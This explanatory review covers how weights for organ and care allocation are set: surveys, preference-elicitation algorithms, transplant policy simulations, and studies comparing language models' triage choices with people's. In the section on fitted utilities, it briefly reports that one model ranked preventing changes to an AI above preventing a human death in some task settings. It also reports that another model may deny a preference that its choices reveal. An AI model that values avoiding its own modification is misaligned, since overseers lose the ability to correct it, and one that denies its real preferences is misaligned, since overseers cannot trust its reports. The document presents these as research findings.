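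Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member institutions and had earlier stressed the harm to equity, also saw a case in favor. On reflection, Sinha thought that giving more weight to distance might reduce the incentive to keep candidates waiting until they are extremely ill. More people might then get transplants at a stage when they would do well, even if deaths on the waiting list rose for a time. Sinha also noted that a proportional cut preserves the relationships among the other attributes. This is correct, so two candidates at the same hospital keep their order, but it doesn't help Hugo, who is competing with someone 800 miles closer to the donor.

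Both surveys had put placement efficiency last. Its 10% weight in the original lung score was the only one that exactly matched the community survey. The Board's decision could still be right, since most participants had probably never thought about what happens when a ranking is too complicated to follow, and the survey gave no information about it. But the Board has not claimed that people's priorities changed, and it didn't ask them. Whether the public or the experts should have the final say on such a weight is a separate dispute.

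### What remains undecided

The emergency change lapses in May 2027, twelve months after taking effect, unless the Board adopts or replaces it first. Public comment closed on July 3, 2026, and the Board is supposed to vote again after reviewing the comments. HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) lists several recent Board decisions, including new protections for donors and a higher registration fee, but none on the lung score. According to the update, the Board will next meet in person on September 28–29.

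The network plans to track transplant rates, deaths on the waiting list, travel distances and out-of-sequence allocation before and after the change, broken down by blood type, region and other characteristics. At a Board meeting in June, one member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, to help judge the lung change, and was told that staff were still developing them (OPTN, 2026). Out-of-sequence allocation was already falling before May 2026, so a further fall would not by itself show that the new weights worked. The network sensibly treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period in its analysis, since attention to the problem had grown but the weights had not changed.

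Work on other composite scores has stopped for now. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), published in January, says the agency directed the network to pause related continuous distribution policy until it has dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. A working group has drafted a standard definition of an organ "offer", a faster route for kidneys that are hard to place, and ways to improve compliance. OPTN (2026) reports that by April the group had a definition and criteria for the kidney route, but that implementing them would depend on computer systems and timing. HRSA's updates in May and August announce no end to the pause, so the kidney score has no adoption date.

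## Choices between the outcomes of whole policies

Researchers can ask what the whole allocation system should achieve, such as fewer deaths or more years of life, instead of how much urgency or distance should count. An algorithm can then find a rule for ranking patients that achieves those goals. This approach values the rule only for its results.

### Twenty-five policies for critical care beds

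Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos (2020), in *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, simulated the allocation of critical care beds to COVID-19 patients in the United Kingdom from April to mid-July 2020. They generated 25 policies at random. Each policy scored patients by age and days waited, and gave available beds to those with the highest scores. For each policy, the simulation estimated the life-years saved and the chances that people of different ages would get a bed and survive.

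The researchers wanted committee members to compare policies by these results, but in this first paper they simulated the committee too. A program asked two simulated members up to ten questions, then recommended the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the group, and the worst case is the largest shortfall possible given the members' answers. Well-chosen questions led to much lower regret than random ones. The researchers expected a real committee to treat the recommendation as a starting point for discussion.

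Real people answered the questions in a later study. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, analyzed answers from 193 paid online workers, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. For each policy, participants saw 14 figures: total life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. They answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random, then compared the policies recommended from each set of answers. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the other.

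That final question is a good test, because it asks people whether they prefer the recommendation. The study is weaker evidence about how much people's values differ. The researchers point out that 128 of the 193 participants gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. But ten questions with three possible answers (either policy, or no preference) allow 59,049 sequences, so a careless answer or two could make people with the same priorities look unique. The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, which is less than 19 seconds for each comparison of 28 figures. People's final choices are better evidence of disagreement, because they were spread over many policies, although a few were popular.

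Every option came from a simulated policy, so participants could not ask for a combination of results that no policy can deliver. The drawback is that they could only end up with one of 25 randomly generated rules.

### Letting an algorithm find the means

A program can also search for a new rule, as *FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015) does for kidney exchange. Experts choose a goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible, and the program learns from past data which matches serve that goal over time. In tests on real exchange data, the program was more efficient than the usual method, even when the program's goal enforced equity and the usual method aimed only for efficiency. The usual method did worse because it ignores patients who will arrive later. Some of the apparent conflict between equity and efficiency therefore came from poor planning, and a committee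 that compared only existing rules could have mistaken it for a moral trade-off.

Experts set the goal in *FutureMatch*, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues asked respondents to set the goal for heart transplants in the United States. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the same group, argues that asking people about patients' attributes gives them an optimization problem that computers solve better.

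The heart study describes a policy by six results:

- the average years of life that a donor heart adds, compared with staying on the waiting list
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for people from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for people who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies
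- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two hypothetical policies. In the researchers' example, option B adds 10.4 years per heart, compared with 9.7 for option A, and prevents 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer people from distressed communities get a heart. Respondents could pick either option or answer "too close to call". The options didn't have to be achievable, because the researchers wanted weights that would still be usable if the supply of hearts or medical practice changed.

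### Cutting and sieving

The algorithm assumes that each respondent has fixed weights for the six results. It begins by eliminating weights that conflict with the answers. Suppose only life-years and waitlist survival matter, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. Policy A scores 0.8 on life-years and 0.6 on survival, and policy B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A respondent who chooses A must have

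0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.5. One answer has removed half of the possible weights, and later answers narrow the range further, as in adaptive questioning about individual patients.

With six results, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region instead of a line, and each answer cuts that region. The algorithm places each cut near the middle of what is left, in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. It allows a small margin for error, so that one wrong answer to a close question doesn't exclude the person's true weights.

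This method can stall before it reaches the desired precision, so the algorithm switches to sieving after at most 30 cuts. Sieving starts with millions of candidate profiles. The squares of each profile's six scores add up to 1, as the squares of the two scores do for A and B. Under this restriction, a person's favorite profile has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding that profile reveals the weights. For example, someone whose weights for life-years and survival are in the ratio 4 to 3 will like A best, because its scores are 0.8 and 0.6.

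The sieve works in rounds:

1. The algorithm draws a small random batch of candidates and adds the best one found so far.
2. The respondent puts the batch in order by comparing pairs.
3. The algorithm removes every candidate that, given this order and the earlier cuts, cannot beat the winner.
4. It repeats this until only a few candidates remain, and the respondent compares those directly.

If the answers contain no errors, each round removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average, which limits the expected number of questions. Wrong answers weaken this guarantee because the algorithm combines several answers in each inference, and their errors can add up. In simulations with six results, random questions failed to reach the target precision within 250 questions, and sieving alone took more than 100 at the finer settings. Cutting alone took up to about 50, and combining the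 two took fewer. A rival method needed about as few questions as the combination, but the combination had 30% less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

### Why the researchers assume linearity

Zilberstein and colleagues assume fixed weights because they can prove that a much weaker assumption isn't enough.

If researchers assume only that preferences are monotone, meaning that nobody objects to an improvement in any result, the number of questions they need grows exponentially with the number of results in the worst case. Consider the profiles that do equally well on half the results and score 0 on the rest. There are 20 of these for six results, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty. Of everything on offer, one person might be satisfied only with some of these profiles, and another person only with a different selection. To find a profile that satisfies both, a program has to determine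 whether their selections overlap, which in the worst case takes a number of bits of information proportional to the number of profiles. An answer with three options carries less than two bits, so the number of questions has to grow as fast as the number of profiles.

The proof shows that researchers need some restriction on preferences, but not that the restriction has to be linearity. It also concerns the worst case, and 20 profiles is not a large number. An additive formula with curves, like the lung score, is an obvious compromise between a linear formula and no restriction at all.

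### What 26 people wanted

The researchers invited members of academic communities, and 26 people finished. Each answered about 40 questions (range 17 to 74), then ten random test questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a prediction also counts as correct when the model's scores for the two options contradict the answer by no more than 0.1. This margin is generous because the current heart policy and the researchers' new one differ by only 0.133 on their scale.

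Half of the respondents also explained some of their answers. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which could have accounted for thresholds or exceptions that fixed weights miss. The best of them predicted 79.2% of these respondents' test answers, and the linear model predicted 82.3%, a difference of four answers out of 130. The researchers take this as support for linearity, but the language models may have been poor at the task. Fitting curves to the same answers would test linearity more directly, especially since many people use thresholds when they judge individual patients.

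To turn the average weights into a policy, the researchers computed the best possible allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of who would arrive and when. They then trained a neural network to imitate it without that knowledge, and tested the result on April to December 2019. The last column below shows how much each result adds to the new policy's lead, calculated from the published weights and ranges:

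| Result | Range for scaling | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | New policy | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years per heart | 5–22 | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.10 | +0.121 |
| Waitlist survival | 50–100% | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | +0.001 |
| Transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.5% | +0.004 |
| Rate, distressed communities | 20–80% | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 66.2% | +0.011 |
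| Rate, hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 59.5% | +0.002 |
| Miles per heart | 0–1,000 | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 731 | −0.005 |

The current policy scores 0.308 and the new one 0.441. An allocation with perfect foresight scores 0.466, so the new policy achieves 95% of the best possible score and the current policy 66%.

### How far the new policy is aligned with human values

Zilberstein and colleagues call the new policy significantly better aligned with human values. It is better than the current policy on five of the six results, so only a respondent who gave distance enormous weight would prefer the current one. The new policy's lead therefore doesn't depend much on whom the researchers asked.

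But for the same reason, the survey contributed little to that lead. A greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life-years to gain scores 0.430, achieving 92% of the improvement without asking anyone about their values. The respondents' weights account for the remaining 0.011. Compared with the greedy rule, the new policy gives up about a tenth of a life-year per heart and raises the transplant rate in distressed communities from 60.8% to 66.2%. People might well disagree about that trade, so who answered the survey matters more here.

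Of the 26 respondents, 14 had a doctorate and only one lived in the South. The researchers compare the sample size with the number of large heart transplant centers in the country, but that doesn't make the sample representative of those centers or of patients. They also excluded another 22 people who quit the survey, after eight questions on average. Some may have been bored, but others may have found the trade-offs too hard or objectionable, in which case the average leaves out the people least comfortable with this way of choosing.

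Those who finished also disagreed widely. The standard deviation for hard-to-match patients is larger than the mean, so a few people must have given them a lot of weight while most gave them little. With 26 respondents, the averages for life-years and waitlist survival have standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04, so survival could have come first in another sample. These results also don't settle whether designers should average such different views.

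The order of the weights also depends on the scales. The weight of 0.37 is for an improvement from 5 to 22 years per heart, although none of the simulated policies exceeded about 10. If the scale had stopped at 13.5 years, the same trade-offs would have given life-years a weight of about 0.23 and survival about 0.34. Changing the scale doesn't affect which policy is best for one person, because the weights change with it, but it can affect which is best for a group when their weights are averaged. Suppose one respondent gives life-years 0.8 and survival 0.2, and another gives the reverse, so both weights average 0.5. If the life-years scale is halved and each person's weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the averages become 0.39 for life-years and 0.61 for survival. Converted back to the original scale, life-years now count 27% more than survival, although neither person's preferences have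 changed.

The headline ratios have a similar weakness, because they depend on where each scale starts. All the policies get about 0.21 points for waitlist survival because about 87% of patients survive under any of them and the scale starts at 50%. If the scale started at 87% and each further percentage point of survival added as much to the score as before, the current policy's ratio would fall from 0.66 to 0.39 and the new policy's from 0.95 to 0.90. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight, and the greedy rule closes 77%. These percentages don't depend on where the scales start.

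Most of the improvement comes from more than doubling the estimated life-years gained per heart. The simulation uses statistical models to predict how long patients would live with and without a transplant, and the new policy uses such predictions to choose recipients. If the models overestimate the gain for certain patients, the policy will tend to choose them, and the simulation will include the overestimate in the improvement.

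The simulation also uses the 2019 patient records unchanged, but doctors adapt to the rules. Anagnostides and colleagues report that when new rules in 2018 gave higher priority to patients on a type of heart pump, the share of transplant recipients who had been on one rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. They suspect that some doctors chose the pump to move patients up the list, though they accept that doctors may also have been correcting for an imperfect measure of urgency. A new policy would create new incentives, and the 2019 records don't include doctors' responses to them.

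The researchers did not ask the 26 respondents to choose among the projected results of the current policy, the greedy rule and the new policy. This would have been a simple test, and Johnston and colleagues did something similar at the end of their 2023 study.

### What a good total can hide

Asking about outcomes does remove the need to specify one kind of context. If the goal is to prevent infections, nobody has to write an exception that puts nurses first in an epidemic, because the algorithm can calculate when they should come first.

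In the researchers' illustration, 53.5% of untransplanted patients survive the year under one option and 67.4% under the other, but about 87% survive under every policy in the simulation. People may value an extra percentage point of survival differently when far fewer patients are dying, and a linear model fitted to the first situation can't represent that difference.

The six results leave out claims that depend on the past, such as Ben's as a former donor. In a preliminary survey about heart allocation that Anagnostides and colleagues cite, participants gave past living donors a weight of 13.9%. It seems to them that the weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients, although rewarding donors might encourage more people to donate. A weight of zero follows if only future results matter, but some participants may have wanted to repay a debt to past donors, which none of the six results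 includes.

Averages can also hide who benefits. Suppose that of 100 hard-to-match patients, 80 have blood type O and 20 have antibodies against most donors. A policy that gives hearts to 60 of the first group and none of the second has the same 60% transplant rate as one that gives hearts to 60% of each group. Similarly, a policy that aims for life-years may often pass over older patients, who usually have fewer years to gain, but respondents in the heart study saw no figures by age. The COVID-19 study showed results for six age groups, which is partly why each comparison involved 28 figures.

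Designers can reduce this problem by asking people beforehand which results they want to be shown, as Johnston and colleagues suggest. Freedman and colleagues similarly asked people which attributes of kidney patients should count. But no list will cover everything, so designers should also show people some of the decisions behind the totals, such as a case where the new policy passes over a former donor for someone who would live a few months longer.

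Some people will object to such decisions even though they chose the results that require them. They may have noticed a claim that the list of results left out, in which case the designer should add it. Or they may be reacting to the one patient they can see and forgetting the others whom the policy saves. The designer can test this by telling them how many life-years or transplants would be lost if such cases were decided differently, and asking whether they still object.

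## Tests of language models against human allocation choices

Nearly all the methods described so far reduce a patient or a policy to a short list of attributes. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can instead read a description of the whole situation, including, for example, that there is an epidemic or that another kidney will probably arrive next week. Designers might not have to list every context in advance and elicit a ranking for each. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that choices between triage patients are unlikely to fit one set of preferences over factors such as age, because the factors interact.

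A language model that can read about a situation may not respond to it as people would. Matching people's responses can mean at least three things. Suppose 70% of people would choose one patient, Ada, over another, Ben. A model that matches the majority always picks Ada. One that matches the spread of opinion picks her 70% of the time, or reports how people split. One that matches a particular person picks whichever patient that person would choose.

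### Kidney choices and the majority

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared the choices of nine language models with people's, using pairs of patients from earlier surveys. Fourteen pairs came from McElfresh and colleagues and described each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The patients differed in only one of these in nine pairs and in more than one in the other five. Each model answered the full set of 14 questions 60 times, in the order that people had seen them. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than those in use now, so current ones might answer differently.

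When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Most people also favored the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the patient with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with most people when age and drinking also differed.

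The models also weighed attributes against each other differently than people did. The researchers gave them the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, and every model agreed with people about which two ranked highest and which two lowest. For the other four, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People make exceptions, such as preferring a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks to a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. These three models followed rules more rigid than a weighted sum, even though they could have taken any detail into account.

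On Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, the models matched the near-unanimous human answer. On several of the controversial pairs, most models and most people chose different patients. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. A designer who tested a model only on easy pairs would miss these differences.

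### Matching the spread of opinion

Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. The models' figures ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). These must refer to each model's own most frequent answer, because a model that consistently reversed the human majority on one pair would score at least 7%. They therefore measure how consistently each model answers, not how often it agrees with people.

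Steadiness isn't a fault in itself. The human figure comes from many people, and one person who answered the same easy questions 60 times might be just as steady. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would query one model repeatedly, so a view held by a sixth of the public might never appear in its answers.

The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, whereas people did so in 30% of cases. When the researchers replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", most models still almost always picked a patient.

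They then fine-tuned four smaller models, which means training them further on examples, in this case 30 answers from each of 132 people. They tested the models on each person's remaining ten answers:

| Model | Had to choose: before | After | Could flip a coin: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
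| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning helped a good deal and brought the models' choices about drinking and dependents closer to people's. But a simple program that learned a series of yes-or-no tests from the same answers, shown in the last row, did about as well as the best language model. With only three attributes to read, the language models gained no advantage from being able to understand a description.

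The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of people's flips. If people flip in 30% of cases, a program that flipped at random would get 70% of its flips wrong, so the models were not clearly better than chance. However, the prompts described the two patients but not the respondent, so a model could not predict which of the 132 people would flip on a given pair. For a designer who wants to match the spread of opinion, a fairer test would be whether the models flipped most often on the pairs where the most people did.

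Models also struggle to reproduce disagreement among doctors. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 doctors and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The cases range from transplants to psychiatry, and each offers two defensible recommendations that favor different values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) or justice. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same recommendation. Each model answered every case ten times. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times, and it was at least as consistent on the cases that divided doctors.

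The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. A patient who read one might think the model could easily have made the opposite recommendation, even though it would almost always make the same one again.

Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and each doctor gave to the four values, and found that the models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did. A hospital could therefore get a range of views by consulting several models, but those views might not split in the same proportions as the views of doctors or patients.

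Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of 95% of the doctors. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. These percentages depend on how the cases are labeled, meaning which values each recommendation is said to promote or violate. When other doctors relabeled the cases, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The ranking of models by distance from the doctors changed less.

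### Blame, equality and who decides

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found that some models nearly always choose a lottery. They tested 19 versions of 12 models, running seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In their main scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The kidney can go to either patient or to one chosen at random.

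In a related scenario, people and models gave nearly the same average rating of the patient's responsibility for the harmful behavior, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But 67.6% of people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Most model versions almost always chose at random. They also rated deciding on the basis of the behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7).

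The models' preference for the random option seems to contradict *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in which models rarely flipped a coin and usually chose the lighter drinker. Hosseini and colleagues tested other wordings of the option, including "flip a coin", and the models still chose it. They attribute the difference to the scenario, in which the patients are otherwise identical and the behavior has the same medical effects for both. In the earlier study, heavy drinking might have meant that the new kidney would fail sooner. If that explanation is right, the models were responding to prognosis, while most people in the later study were responding to blame.

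A version about hip replacements offers some support. In it, smoking doesn't cause the illness but complicates recovery, so it affects how much the surgery helps. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. Most models changed much less, and the overall shift was not statistically significant. The later study also used newer models, so running them on the original 14 pairs would be a useful check.

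The models' answers depended more than people's on whether the patient could have known the risks. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of kidneys going to the other patient fell from 37.4% when the patient knew the risks to 12.6% when the patient had no access to the information. People's judgments barely changed. Many ethicists would agree that this difference should matter, but the models' answers are still a poor match for the majority's judgments.

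Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, also report a leaning toward equality. They gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases, each with two options that promote different values. When one option promoted justice, each model chose it between 57% and 70% of the time. The largest share of these choices favored equal distribution of resources rather than priority for the patients in greatest need.

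The study's "equality" label may mislead, because its definition asks whether a very expensive therapy takes up too much of a limited budget. Someone could refuse to pay $2 million for one patient because the money would save more people elsewhere, but that would be maximizing benefit rather than treating people equally. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would choose differently from the models.

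Zhao and colleagues found that the models differed little, whereas Chandak and colleagues found substantial variety. The two studies used different cases and mostly different models. Zhao and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer, while Chandak and colleagues asked for a written recommendation from the point of view of an experienced physician. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

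In the rare disease cases, the odds that GPT models would choose the option promoting autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the researchers didn't compare versions of the same case that differed only in the decider. Committees appeared mostly in cases about justice, which the models tended to favor anyway, so the models may have chosen autonomy less often in those cases because the alternative was justice. Randomly assigning the decider would show whether it affects the models' choices.

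### Rankings that contradict themselves

Allocating housing means ranking hundreds of households rather than choosing between two. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models (versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) compare pairs of homeless households from St. Louis and pairs of emergency patients. They then combined the answers into rankings and measured two kinds of consistency.

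One measure of consistency is how often a model contradicts itself within a run by putting A before B, B before C and C before A. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three would form a circle like this. The researchers' score is 1 if there are no circles and 0 if there are as many as possible. In a long list, one circle in every 20 sets gives a score of about 0.8. The other measure is how closely the final rankings from two separate runs agree.

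Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen had the most in three of them, yet its rankings agreed best between runs, so a ranking can be stable even when many of the comparisons behind it contradict each other. Adding households while comparing the same share of pairs made the final rankings more stable, because each household took part in more comparisons, but the share of circles stayed about the same. The place of a household in a circle depends partly on how the program resolves the contradiction, even if the household would get a similar place in another run.

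Neither measure shows whether the ranking is good. A model that always put the least urgent patients first would score perfectly on both. Larger models may also have fewer circular preferences than these three.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives. They swapped the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first, then fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome. In the largest of the models, the chance of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%.

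They used a form of the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as in the Moral Machine voting system, that gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and its own variance *σ*²(*x*). The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ converts the lead into a probability using the bell curve. The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, but reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior.

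Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results are exchange rates, the quantities of two things that have equal utility for a model. To calculate them, the researchers assume that the utility of *N* units of something is *a* ln *N* + *b*. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan, though the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small differences in utility. If *a* is 1 for lives in both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for one country, then one life there is worth *e*^2.3, or about ten, lives in the other. If the gap were 1.4, the rate would be about four. An allocation formula needs such rates, so it matters how reliable they are.

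Language models' choices hold up fairly well against changes of wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) challenges Mazeika and colleagues' utilities on other grounds, but reports that they survived rephrasing and translation. Rewording may affect choices between concrete options less than statements of principle. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that it moved models' results by 9.3% on a values questionnaire but only 2.5% on decisions in scenarios. Similarly, when Chandak and colleagues paraphrased their medical cases, fewer than 9% of recommendations changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. When they reversed the ethical content of the key sentences, 23% changed, which is a clear response to content, although more than three quarters of the recommendations stayed the same.

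The task in which the question is asked matters more. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes was almost the same in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another, and a factor of 1.5 was enough to change whether Ada or Ben got the kidney.

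The figure of 2.47 depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice to set the utility of "no change" to 0, and ratios become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to 0. Their rank results don't have this problem. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the order was least stable for animals, human lives and the model's own survival. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI outranked preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for none when no task was stated.

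People's priorities also change with the situation, often for good reasons. But the stakes for the people whose lives depend on the decision are the same whether the answer appears in an essay or on Reddit. A hospital that tested a model with questions without context could get different trade-offs when the same model drafts a committee's report.

### Steering a model toward one person

Designers can also tell a model whose priorities to follow. In the Moment, a program of the US military research agency DARPA, tries this for battlefield triage, where experts often disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA originally planned to show triage professionals decisions made by a human, a system told whose priorities to follow and a system not given that instruction, without saying which was which. It would then ask them whom they would trust to decide (DARPA, 2022).

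For an early test reported in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 scenarios about six attributes of decision-makers. These attributes are effectively dispositions, and include fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (favoring patients who have behaved well). The prompt defined one attribute and told the model to act as someone high or low in it. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has the more serious injuries, and the model treats the thief first unless it is steered toward high moral desert.

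Hu and colleagues also used a weighted vote. They sampled five answers with the "high" instruction and five with the "low" one, and subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose a model picks A four times and B once under "high", but A all five times under "low". A scores 4 − 5 = −1 and B scores 1 − 0 = 1, so the program chooses B. This offsets the model's general leaning toward A. The table shows how often three of the models made the choice that fit the target:

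| Model | Target | No steering | Instruction only | Instruction and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | High | 49.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| | Low | 50.6% | 76.1% | 86.4% |
| Mistral 7B | High | 54.5% | 73.0% | 80.5% |
| | Low | 45.5% | 64.2% | 84.9% |
| Falcon 7B | High | 60.6% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| | Low | 39.4% | 38.6% | 48.9% |

Steering worked well for two of these models and failed for Falcon. All of them are small and long out of date. The scenarios were also easy in one respect, because the researchers wrote them so the right answer would be obvious to anyone who understood the definition. The results show that a model can follow a description of a disposition, but they don't show that it can imitate a particular medic.

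Later tests used real people. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 US military members with medical roles, mostly combat medics. They measured four attributes, including how much each person favors their own unit and how much they blame patients for their injuries. Steered models came closer than unsteered ones to profiles taken from participants. When participants had to delegate to either a steered or an unsteered model, they chose the steered one 85% of the time.

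The link with trust was weaker. Participants trusted a model more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. McVay and colleagues' summary also doesn't report what share of a person's choices the steered model matched, the figure most useful to a designer who wants to match one person.

Other methods of matching language models to individual people have had less encouraging results. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, showing a model a few of a person's answers did not recover that person's preferences. In the heart transplant study, language models given people's own explanations predicted no better than fixed weights. Steering in the DARPA program may work better because researchers first elicit the person's preferences and then give the model a finished profile to apply.

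Like a context-free ranking, that profile gives each person only one level of each attribute, so a medic who favors their own unit in combat but not after an earthquake would need two profiles. McVay and colleagues report that attributes measured with written scenarios also predicted whom people treated and evacuated first in virtual reality. This is some evidence that the attributes carry over to a more realistic setting, though the summary gives no effect sizes. The UK's defense laboratory, Dstl, ran a similar trial in October 2025, but its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results. A stronger test would put the same medics and their steered models through both a battle and a civilian disaster, and check whether the models' choices change when the medics' do.

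## Arguments about whether survey answers should guide machines

Researchers who compare language models with people usually treat the people's answers as the standard. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that a high score on such a test shows only that a program agrees with public opinion. Unlike an image-recognition test, which can use correct labels, a test built on dilemmas has only survey answers to stand in for moral facts. The same doubt applies to any formula whose weights come from a survey, since Ada may not be the right person to receive the kidney even if most people would give it to her.

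### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, describe inferring what should be done from what people prefer as the naturalistic fallacy. A survey may show that most people would choose Ada for a kidney, but no description alone can prove that a surgeon should give it to her. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect what people prefer. Kim and colleagues consider that premise plainly unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

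The word "utility" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. A score fitted to people's choices measures what they prefer, and those preferences may come from prejudice. Utilitarians use the word for something they regard as good in itself, such as happiness. A program that picks the option with the highest fitted score therefore doesn't necessarily maximize utility in the moral sense.

Persad agrees that a survey can't make an answer right, and gives another reason. Respondents choose between Ada and Ben by thinking about the patients, not by looking up what other respondents said, so the survey relies on a way of reaching moral conclusions other than surveying people.

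A survey could still be evidence of what is right. Persad points to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns people who form their views independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem therefore supports trusting the majority only when people judge independently and tend to be right, and a widely shared prejudice violates both conditions.

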